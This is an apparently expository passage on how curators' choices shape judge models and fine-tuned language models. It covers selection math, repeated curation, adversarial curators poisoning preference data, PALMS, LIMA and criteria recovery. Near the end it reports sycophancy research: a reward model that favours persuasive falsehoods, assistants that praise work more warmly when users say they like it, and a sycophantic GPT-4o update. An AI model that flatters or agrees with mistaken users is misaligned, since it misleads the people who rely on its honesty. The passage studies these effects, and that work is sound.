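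People often disagree with each other, so a fair standard for a judge model is whether it agrees with a group of people about as well as one of them does. The *alternative annotator test*, from 2025, leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out does. The model is allowed to do slightly worse because it's cheaper, and it passes if it succeeds for at least half of the people.

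In a simplified example, three people judge the same pairs. The first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. A judge model agrees with the first person 70% of the time, the second 65%, and the third 60%.

| Person left out | Their average agreement with the other two | The model's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 62.5% |
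| Second | 68% | 65% |
| Third | 64% | 67.5% |

The model does better than only one of the three people. With an allowance of 5 points, it would do well enough against two of them to pass, so the team should choose the allowance before seeing the results. The full test also checks whether the differences could be due to chance.

A model can pass and still be wrong, because the test measures only agreement with these people, who may all favour longer responses. The test needs at least three people, because with only two, each comparison would depend on one person's taste. The curator and the second judge in the invented project aren't enough.

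With only one curator, high agreement between the judge model and the curator may only mean that the model has copied the curator's taste. This can easily happen if the team writes the curator's preferences into the prompt, includes some of the curator's verdicts as examples, or trains the model on those verdicts.

The second judge can help detect such copying. Suppose that a judge model with an ordinary prompt agrees with the curator and the second judge on 65% of pairs each. The team then adds 20 of the curator's verdicts to the prompt and tests the model on the remaining pairs. If agreement rises to 78% with the curator but falls to 62% with the second judge, the model has mostly learned what the curator likes. If agreement rises with both, the model has probably learned something that both judges value.

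A model that copies the curator's taste can still be useful, for instance to sort thousands of new revisions that the curator has no time to read. But the team shouldn't count it as a second vote, because it will tend to repeat the curator's mistakes.

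## How one curator's choices shape a trained model

A judge model that has seen 20 of the curator's verdicts may start to copy the curator's taste. A model fine-tuned on the responses the curator picks can also copy it, even if the curator wrote none of them. The curator's choices change how often each kind of response appears in the training data, and the model learns those proportions.

### Selection as reweighting

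Write $p(y)$ for the probability that a model gives response $y$ to a prompt, and $s(y)$ for the chance that the curator keeps that response when it comes up. A model that perfectly learned the kept responses would give $y$ with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,s(y)}{\sum_z p(z)\,s(z)}.$$

If the curator is twice as likely to keep one response as another, training doubles the first response's probability relative to the second. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, however much the curator would have liked it.

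Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question directly half the time and hedges the other half. It writes two answers each time, and the curator picks one. When the pair is mixed, the curator picks the direct answer 70% of the time. A quarter of the pairs contain two direct answers and half are mixed, so the share of direct answers among the picks is

$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.60.$$

If the team retrains the model on the picks and repeats the process, a direct share of $q$ becomes

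$$q_{\text{new}} = q^2 + 2q(1-q) \times 0.7.$$

The share of unhedged answers rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 78% over three rounds, and reaches 99% after ten. The curator still prefers the hedged answer in 30% of mixed pairs, but by then the model hardly ever writes one.

In the invented project, the curator chooses among revised responses, so the reviser's habits determine the starting mix of direct and hedged responses. Suppose 100 of the 200 revisions are direct and 100 are hedged. If the curator keeps 70 direct ones and 42 hedged ones, 62.5% of the 112 kept revisions are direct.

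Selection also changes properties the curator never thought about. If $u$ is any property of a response, such as its length, then selection changes the average of $u$ by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u, s)}{\mathbb{E}[s]},$$

where the covariance measures whether responses with more of the property are more likely to be kept. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to study natural selection. If the direct revisions average 90 words and the hedged ones 120, choosing among them lowers the average length from 105 words to about 101, even if the curator was thinking only about directness.

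These formulas describe the training data. A real model won't match 112 examples exactly, and it may apply what it learns from them to quite different prompts.

### What happens when the choosing is repeated

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where repeated curation leads. In each round, the current model produces $K$ responses, and the curator picks response $x_k$ with probability

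$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the *reward*, a score for how much the curator likes a response. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model trains only on the responses the curator picks.

The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- The curator's reward function stays the same in every round.
- The reward has a highest value, $r_*$, and the first model has some chance of producing responses that reach it.
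- Each new model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, which would take unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Under these assumptions, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when the curator's liking for the model's responses varies most. In the example above, values of $e^r$ of 7 for direct answers and 3 for hedged ones produce the 70% preference. The average starts at 5 and the variance at 4, so the formula guarantees a first-round gain of about 0.29, while the actual gain is 0.4.

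As the rounds continue, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. The final model produces only the responses with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did. If two kinds of answer tie as the curator's favorite, both will remain, but any kind the curator likes even slightly less will eventually disappear.

Giving the curator more responses to choose from speeds this up. With four responses per round instead of two, the direct share would rise from 50% to 65% in the first round, and with a very large number it would rise to 70%. In that limit, Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of choosing and retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning on the curator's reward with a penalty of weight $1/t$ for departing from the first model. A team that repeatedly fine-tunes on its favourite responses is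 thus optimising for the curator's preferences without training a reward model.

The researchers also tested repeated curation with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and used simulated choices to select 2,500 for retraining. When the choices favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as airplanes, the generator came to produce mostly airplanes. In a second test, the choices favoured any picture that the classifier recognised with confidence, whatever its class. Over ten rounds, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a curator who only wants clear answers could end up with a model that avoids subjects that are hard to explain clearly.

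### Mixing in real data

Adding data that the curator didn't select slows or stops the drift. Suppose half of each round's training data is human-written text in which direct and hedged answers are equally common. The share of direct answers then settles at about 60% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth of the data is human-written, it settles at about 88%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the training data includes real data, the average of $e^r$ still stays above its starting level. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data if the real share exceeds $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses the curator chooses from. The real share must therefore be more than half for two responses and more than three-quarters for four. In their image test, where two-thirds of the training data was real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average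 reward rose and then levelled off.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that under the same condition the model converges to a single end point, whatever model the team starts with. It also shows that without real data, small differences in a curator's preferences can have large effects. A curator who picks the direct answer in 51% of mixed pairs will eventually drive the share of direct answers to 100%, while one who picks it in 49% will drive the share to zero. If half the data were human-written, the same two curators would end up with shares of 50.5% and 49.5%.

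The condition on the real share is stricter than some cases require. In the example, the direct share settles even when only a tenth of the data is human-written, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether real shares below the condition's minimum are enough in general.

### Curators who differ, and curators who mean harm

Zhao and colleagues extend the theory to many curators by adding a random term to each response's reward. The term represents both differences between curators and changes of mind by a single curator. Without real data, the model then converges on the responses with the highest average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ across curators.

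When the curator chooses from a very large number of responses, the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ across curators can favour a divisive response. Suppose half of the curators score a blunt answer 2 points above a bland one, and the other half score it 2 points below. The average reward is the same for both answers, but the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ is about 3.8 times as high for the blunt one, so the model would converge on the blunt answer.

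This rests on the questionable assumption that the random term is independent for each response, as if a different person had scored each one. If one person compares the two answers, the two groups cancel out and each answer wins half the time. The assumption also fits a lone curator badly, because a liking for firm emails doesn't vary at random from one email to the next. That liking belongs in the curator's reward function. The original theorem then applies, so the model converges on whatever this curator likes best.

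Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a case in which a rival company pays people to pick bad responses. If $\phi$ is the share of these malicious curators and $\tilde r$ is their reward function, then with many responses per round the new probability of a response is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

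The outcome for genuine users depends on the covariance between $e^r$ and $e^{\tilde r}$. If it is positive, the malicious curators still tend to pick outputs that genuine users like, and the model keeps improving for those users. If it is negative, the model is no longer guaranteed to improve for them.

In the example with pairs of answers, suppose the malicious curators always pick the hedged answer while everyone else picks the direct one 70% of the time. Hedged answers become more common once malicious curators exceed about 29% of the total. At 40%, direct answers would eventually disappear. If half the data were human-written, the direct share would fall only from 50% to 46%, but the model would still get worse for its users. Wei and Zhang likewise conclude that adding real data is not enough of a defence.

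A well-meaning curator with unusual taste can have the same effect as a malicious one, because the formula includes only people's choices, not their reasons. When one person does all the choosing, $\phi$ is effectively 1, and the result for users depends entirely on how closely that person's taste matches theirs.

### Three parts of a verdict

A simple model helps to show how much of a curator's verdict other people would share. Suppose each curator $j$ gives a number $v_{ij}$ for how strongly they prefer the revision in pair $i$. That number is the sum of three independent parts:

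$$v_{ij} = c_i + t_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the judgment that all curators share, $t_{ij}$ is specific to this curator, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that changes each time the curator judges the pair. If their variances were, to use invented numbers, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the shared part would be half of the variance in a single verdict.

If $m$ curators each judge every pair $n$ times and the team averages the results, the shared part makes up

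$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{0.5}{m} + \dfrac{0.5}{mn}}$$

of the variance.

| Verdicts in the average | Shared part of the variance |
|---|---|
| One curator, once | 50% |
| One curator, twice | 57% |
| One curator, any number of times | At most 67% |
| Two curators, once each | 67% |
| Five curators, once each | 83% |

Adding a second curator helps as much here as having the first repeat their judgments endlessly, because repetition averages out the noise in the first curator's judgments but not the effect of their personal taste.

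Momentary noise in a curator's choices varies from pair to pair, so much of it cancels out when a model trains on a large dataset. A taste that follows a pattern, such as a liking for firm emails, affects the choices in the same way each time, so the model can learn it as easily as it learns the shared judgment. The model can't learn much from a one-off reaction, such as the curator disliking an email because it mentions a street where they once lived.

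The team can estimate the three parts by collecting repeated verdicts on the same pairs. With these variances, two verdicts on a pair would have a correlation of 0.75 if they came from the same curator and 0.5 if they came from different curators. The shared part is then 0.5 of the total variance, the personal part is 0.25 (0.75 minus 0.5), and noise is the remaining 0.25.

The shared part may include a common bias. Suppose 40% of its variance comes from a preference for long answers that all curators have, and 60% from real differences in quality. Quality would then account for 50% of the variance in the average verdict of five curators, and at most 60% with any number of curators.

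### What a model learns from pairs

Training on pairs of baseline and revised responses can teach a model any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of DPO, every pair has equal weight and pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

Suppose that in 160 of the invented project's 180 decisive pairs, the reviser ends the revision with an offer of further help, which no baseline has. The curator doesn't care about the offer and prefers the revision in 100 of those 160 pairs. The model gets 100 pushes towards making the offer and 60 away from it, a net of 40 towards. Suppose also that 30 revisions correct a factual error and 28 of them win. That gives a net of 26 pushes towards correcting errors, so the offer gets more support than accuracy does.

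With more training, the model may learn that a correction predicts a win better than an offer does, since revisions win 93% of pairs with a correction and 62.5% of pairs with an offer. But only 20 revisions lack the offer, which is too few to show clearly that the offer makes no difference. Plain fine-tuning on the winners would be worse in this respect, because 100 of the 112 examples contain the offer and there are no losing examples to counteract them. The team could delete the offer from half of the revisions before the curator sees them.

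Revisions often differ from the originals in length in a consistent way, as they did when HelpSteer3's editors revised code. Phrasing can also differ consistently if the reviser has favourite words.

#### Contrastive revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' method, CLAIR, makes minimal revisions that leave most of the text unchanged, so more of the training signal concerns the edit.

The drawback is that a reviser's habits don't cancel out over a large dataset, whereas many of the differences between separately written answers are random and tend to. Because CLAIR has no judge, it always labels the revision as better, so no pair counts against a habit. In the example above, all 160 offers of help would count as improvements. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' sample revision, the flourish about Paris gets the same label as the corrected number of restaurants.

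Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a training method for cases where the model may already write better than the winning response. It lets a team specify whether that response should become more or less likely, but it doesn't distinguish corrections from stylistic flourishes.

### Learning to write like a particular annotator

Models can pick up annotators' personal habits from training data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which paid workers had written questions or sentences. When they told BERT, an early language model, who had written each example, its accuracy rose on all three datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

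The model could also identify prolific writers from the text alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, another set of questions, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from writers whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

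The new writers' questions might just have been harder. To check, the researchers moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question sets, so much of the difficulty had come from unfamiliar writing. The effect was marginal for MNLI, the largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples by 380 people. A small dataset by a few people is at greater risk, and the invented project has 112 examples and one curator.

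Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, treat such habits as worth learning. They used two datasets in which the same four people had labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one, people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

The researchers tried to identify the annotator from the label and explanation, after mathematically removing much of the effect of the sentences themselves. They were right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by guessing. When they averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. A fine-tuning set with a single curator also contains many examples of that person's habits, so even habits that are hard to see in one example can be obvious across the set.

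Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate each annotator. They fine-tuned a small model on one annotator's work, then continued with DPO. In each pair, the chosen text was that annotator's label and explanation, and the rejected text was another annotator's response to the same sentences. In the main version for the dataset described above, both annotators had given the same label. The researchers treated both texts as valid, so the model could learn only how the annotators' ways of explaining differed. Adding DPO made the model's explanations more recognisable as the target annotator's than fine-tuning alone did.

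This is strong evidence that preference training can work without a difference in quality. The team in the invented project would use the same kind of formula, which would teach the curator's style just as effectively. However, the annotators in both studies wrote text, while a curator may only choose between texts that others wrote, so the curator's style is probably less visible in the data. It is also easier to tell four people apart than four hundred.

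### Teaching values with a small dataset

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a few examples can change what a model says about sensitive subjects. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten targeted subjects on which the model had done badly.

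The two researchers, then at OpenAI, chose the values themselves. They wrote positions on eight sensitive topics, drawing on US law and international human rights law. One position was that the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They hired a professional writer to compose the answers and provided outlines for the ten targeted questions. They checked the other answers and changed them to fit their positions.

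To test the result, the researchers asked each model five new questions per topic and collected three answers to each. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the researchers' positions, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average scores for the largest model.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
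| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average across topics rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training data, so the model had learned to do more than repeat a few stock answers. Its accuracy on most general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

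Because the raters scored answers against the researchers' positions, the results show that the model learned those positions, not that the raters shared them. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to answer questions plainly. Solaiman and Dennison's control model, trained on 100 other texts, changed much less, but those texts came from books and Wikipedia and weren't answers to questions.

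The model may have learned the writer's style along with the values in the training text, though the evidence here is only one example. The training answer about beauty describes what "other people" prefer and what "still others" value. When the researchers asked the trained model who the most beautiful person is, it answered that this depends on whom you ask, then listed what "some people", "other people" and "still others" believe.

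#### A normative framework in 2026

Sencar and colleagues applied this idea on a larger scale, using a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts looked for prompts that at least one model answered unacceptably, then wrote, edited or approved a better answer. This produced 2,782 examples for fine-tuning, and the experts' ratings yielded 5,386 preference pairs. In 91% of these pairs, an expert had written the accepted answer, while the rejected answers came from models.

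The researchers added this data to a general training set for a model with 4 billion parameters, where it made up about one in a thousand fine-tuning examples. In a blind comparison on 150 new prompts, three senior experts preferred the model trained with the curated examples in 51.3% of verdicts and the baseline model in 14.4%.

Adding the preference pairs made little further difference. In a direct comparison, the experts preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 28.0% of verdicts and the one trained only on the curated examples in 20.9%. That gap could easily be due to chance.

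The experts often disagreed about individual answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.183 for the comparison between the baseline and the model with the curated examples. Each still preferred the trained model overall. They had led the work on the framework, supervised the training data and written the test prompts, so their verdicts are good evidence that the model moved towards their standard, but other scholars or ordinary users might not prefer it.

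Length may also have influenced the verdicts. The trained model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and longer answers tended to win (correlation 0.355). Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework calls for context and different scholarly opinions, which take space. Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the value of that context from a preference for long answers.

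The gains also varied with the three teams that had prepared the data, each of which supplied 50 test prompts.

| Team | Its training answers credited to people | Trained model preferred on its prompts | Baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 40.7% | 16.0% |

The trained model did best on prompts from Team 1, which had taken almost none of its answers directly from models, and worst on prompts from the team that had taken nearly half of its answers that way. This would fit the idea that answers written by people moved the model furthest from its usual behaviour. With only three teams, though, other explanations are possible. Team 1 also supplied the most examples, and a model that the researchers used for quality control scored Team 1's answers much higher than the other teams' answers.

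## Whether curated examples show quality or the curator's values

A fine-tuned model can meet its curator's standard without being better by anyone else's. The curator in the invented project may have picked 112 revisions because they were more accurate, because they were longer and firmer, or for both reasons. To find out, the team needs tests whose results would differ depending on the reason.

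| Test | Likely result if the choices track quality | Likely result if they track personal taste |
|---|---|---|
| Check facts, limits or code without asking the curator | The curator usually picks the response that passes | Passing makes little difference to the choice |
| Predict the verdicts from simple features such as length | Features add little once the checks are taken into account | A few features predict most verdicts, even when both responses pass |
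| Ask other qualified curators | They mostly pick the same responses | They agree little more often than chance |
| Train a model on the picks and ask outsiders | Outsiders prefer it to a model trained on other revisions | Only the curator prefers it |

Each test can mislead. Length may predict verdicts because the longer response often is better, and other curators may share the first one's bias.

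Suppose that in 60 of the 180 decisive pairs, one response passes a check of facts or word limits and the other fails. The curator picks the passing response in 48 of them, or 80%. This is weak evidence that the curator recognises quality, because the revision passed in 50 of the 60 pairs, so a curator who always picked the revision would have scored 83%. The ten pairs in which the revision failed the check are more informative. If the curator picked the revision in seven of those, they may be missing errors or favouring revisions. Coin flips would produce seven or more about 17% of the time, so the team should create more such pairs by planting errors in good revisions.

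The curator picked the revision in 52 of the checkable pairs, which leaves 60 of the other 120, or half. The revisions' whole lead would then come from pairs with a checkable difference, as one would expect if the reviser mostly fixed errors and the curator mostly rewarded those fixes.

For the last test, the team can compare the 112 winning revisions with the 88 that lost or tied. It could fine-tune one copy of the model on those 88 and another on 88 randomly chosen winners, then have outsiders compare the two models on new prompts. If the curator prefers the model trained on winners and outsiders see no difference, the selection probably conveyed the curator's taste. If nobody sees a difference, the selection may not have mattered. A small effect would be hard to detect without many hundreds of verdicts.

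### LIMA and the case for careful curation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument for hand-picked examples in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

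"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" uses 750 examples from online communities: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. The paper describes the other 250 as written by hand, but its breakdown shows that the authors wrote 200 and took 50 from an existing dataset, editing some slightly. In their own answers, the authors aimed for a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

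Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

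The crowd workers hadn't chosen the training data, so the result is some evidence that the curators' choices pleased other people. But the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. They split into one group that wrote training prompts and another that wrote test prompts, and they acknowledge that contact between the groups led to shared assumptions. They also chose by hand which saved version of the model to keep, using 50 prompts from the training group. The rival systems didn't include the same model trained on 1,000 examples picked by someone else.

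In a smaller but more direct test of the selection, Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. GPT-3.5 rated the first model's responses about half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. The filter removed answers with few votes, but it also removed those under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, those written in the first person and those that mentioned other answers. The half-point difference could therefore come from better content, a style that GPT-3.5 rates highly, or both.

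Using up to 16 times as much data of the same kind made no difference, but adding 30 examples of conversations raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Both results fit the idea that examples mainly teach a format. If that is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants curated examples to convey quality, because fine-tuning would mostly teach manner, the part of a response that the curator's taste influences most.

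### Rivals to hand-picked examples

If careful human selection is what matters, a crude rule should do clearly worse. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) tests one of the crudest rules, training on the longest responses. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the 1,000 longest examples from Open-Hermes, a dataset of about a million. The model scored 6.83 on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which a judge model scores the answers, or 6.97 when they drew the long examples more evenly from the parts of the dataset. Training on the full million gave 7.22.

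A thousandth of the data produced most of the score without anyone reading the examples to judge their quality. The comparison doesn't show that length was responsible, since 1,000 random examples might have done nearly as well, and a judge model may give longer answers higher scores.

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares training on the longest examples with training on random ones, using 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. On five tests, a Llama model trained on the longest examples averaged 50.4, and one trained on random examples averaged 57.4. The gap comes from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, where the models scored 23.0 and 61.1. On the other four tests, the model trained on the longest examples averaged slightly higher, at 57.2 to 56.5. TyDiQA scores how closely an answer's words match a reference,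 so a model that has learned to write at length may lose points even when its answer is right.

Pang and colleagues' method, DS2, uses a language model to rate each example from 0 to 5 and software to correct ratings that look wrong beside those of similar examples. It then selects the highest-rated examples, favoring unusual ones. The researchers selected 1,000 examples with each of three rating models and compared each set with LIMA's 1,000. The columns without TyDiQA average the other four reported scores.

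| Source of the 1,000 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, all five tests | Llama, without TyDiQA | Mistral 7B, all five tests | Mistral, without TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 50.2 | 53.2 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| DS2, rated by Llama | 49.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| DS2, rated by GPT-4o-mini | 54.8 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 47.0 |
| DS2, rated by Mistral | 51.2 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that their machine-selected sets match or surpass LIMA. Most of the five-test averages support this, but the advantage depends on TyDiQA. On the other four tests, the best machine-selected set about equals LIMA and the other two sets are worse, especially with Llama. A fairer conclusion is that a good rating model can replace the human curators on these tests, which still challenges the value of their labour.

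Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models under controlled conditions for the largest comparison, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. Their main comparison used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks. LIMA brought no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, two less carefully curated general datasets, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' claim about the value of careful curation. The researchers also found no consistent benefit from using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000, which supports Zhou and colleagues' claim about quantity.

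The best predictor of improvement was *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Training data that had lower perplexity under the base model tended to help more, while the length of the examples was only modestly related to the gains. A curator can't measure perplexity by reading, and it differs between models, so an example that helps one model may do little for another. Lightly revised responses should have low perplexity because the model wrote most of the text.

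Neither challenge fully refutes LIMA. Both used models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues had found that models of that size trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples. Both also relied mainly on tests with set answers, while LIMA's main claim was about responses that people like. A thousand examples can clearly be enough, but it remains unproven that having a person choose them carefully adds much beyond a suitable format and a good fit with the model.

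### Recovering the criteria from the choices

Another approach is to work backwards from the verdicts to rules that would have produced them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 human choices between responses from a public Anthropic dataset. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then estimated a weight for each feature, with the same kind of formula that Cao and colleagues used for judge models.

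The formula, which used a short list of readable features, predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win, so training a model on the annotators' choices would encourage both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

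A fixed list can't reveal a criterion that nobody thought to include. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose the criteria instead. The name refers to Bai and colleagues' method, which starts from written principles and produces verdicts. This one starts from verdicts and produces principles:

1. A language model reads each pair with its verdict and suggests rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
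2. Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, marking which response it favours or that it doesn't apply.
4. The method discards rules that seldom apply or don't help to reproduce the verdicts, and keeps the best few.

To check that the principles captured more than the judge model's own preferences, the researchers reversed every verdict in a dataset of human judgments. They inferred principles from 65 reversed pairs and gave them to GPT-4o, which then matched 66% of the reversed verdicts on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles.

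The method also found principles for two individual users, from 9 and 12 verdicts. Each user's principles improved predictions of that user's choices but not the other's. With so few verdicts, some rules will fit by luck, and the researchers had no new verdicts to test them on. A useless rule that applied to all nine pairs would match at least eight of the verdicts about 2% of the time, so among 100 such rules, about two would fit that well by chance. The invented project can recover principles from 90 of its decisive pairs and test them on the other 90.

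#### What the criteria show about motive

Neither method can establish why somebody made a choice. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles may match a person's verdicts even if the person didn't use them, and that quite different lists of principles can fit equally well. If almost every factual correction in the invented project also makes the response longer, "prefer the accurate response" and "prefer the longer response" will predict nearly the same verdicts, and more pairs of the same kind won't help distinguish between the two.

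To tell whether a curator prefers accurate responses or longer ones, the team can construct pairs in which the two preferences conflict, for instance by trimming an accurate response until it is shorter than the inaccurate one. If the curator still picks the accurate response, length isn't driving those choices. The curator's motive remains unclear, since they may reject errors out of respect for the truth or because the team lead checks for them. But the model learns from the chosen texts whatever the motive, so it is more important for the team to know what the curator responds to than why.

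A second judge can help show which criteria are personal. The curator and the second judge chose opposite responses in 60 pairs and the same response in 120. Suppose that "pick the firmer response" matches the curator's choice in 45 of the 60 disputed pairs, and therefore the second judge's choice in the other 15, but matches their shared choice in only 60 of the 120 agreed pairs, which is no better than chance. Firmness then accounts for much of their disagreement and none of their agreement. It would take more judges to learn which of the two has the unusual taste.

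### When people prefer one thing and another measure favours something else

Sharma and colleagues also built a test in which preference and truth conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, one response corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user, and the researchers selected it from 4,096 attempts to be as persuasive as possible. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access.

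The workers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable falsehood above the full explanation 45% of the time. When the correction came with no explanation, the falsehood scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. These falsehoods were unusually persuasive, so ordinary ones would probably outscore the truth less often. But training on a reward model's scores pushes a model toward whatever scores well, which can include persuasive errors.

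The workers had no stake in the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably came more from a lack of knowledge than from vanity. A curator judging answers outside their own field is in the same position, so their verdicts will partly reflect how convincing each answer sounds.

OpenAI faced a related conflict in 2025 over a GPT-4o update that proved sycophantic. The company said its metrics looked favourable, but some testers felt uneasy about the model's behaviour. It is hard for an outsider to tell such unease from personal taste, and a favourable overall score can't settle the matter if it also rewards flattery, so a team needs to test for the suspected fault directly. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 by asking five assistants for feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, varying only whether the user claimed to like it. All five gave warmer feedback when the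 user did. A team whose testers are uneasy can run a similar test before deciding whether to trust the testers or the metrics.

People's choices in a comparison can also differ from what they respond to in ordinary life. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They also asked language models to write answers for four levels of popularity. A model then scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and expressive wording.

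When the language models aimed for more popular answers, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real sites, votes rose with emotional appeal and expressive wording, and fell slightly with explicit reasoning. The researchers trained a formula to predict the target popularity of the AI answers from their scores. Its rankings of other AI answers closely matched their target popularity (correlation 0.947), but its rankings of real answers were almost unrelated to their votes (−0.073).

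Some evidence suggests that people like the careful explanations that language models write. When 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones and said which they would like or endorse, they chose the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons (95% interval 52% to 68%). They also judged the real answer more human in 93.3% of the comparisons, so they weren't choosing the AI answers because they mistook them for a person's.

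Votes and side-by-side choices reflect different things, and neither directly measures quality. Ranking answers within each question removes the effect of the question's popularity, but an early answer or one by a well-known writer can still collect more votes. Zhou and colleagues avoided most highly voted Reddit answers for LIMA because jokes and sarcasm often get more votes there than serious information. If a curator's choices fail to predict votes, the reason may be the curator's good judgment.

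### Training on different groups' verdicts

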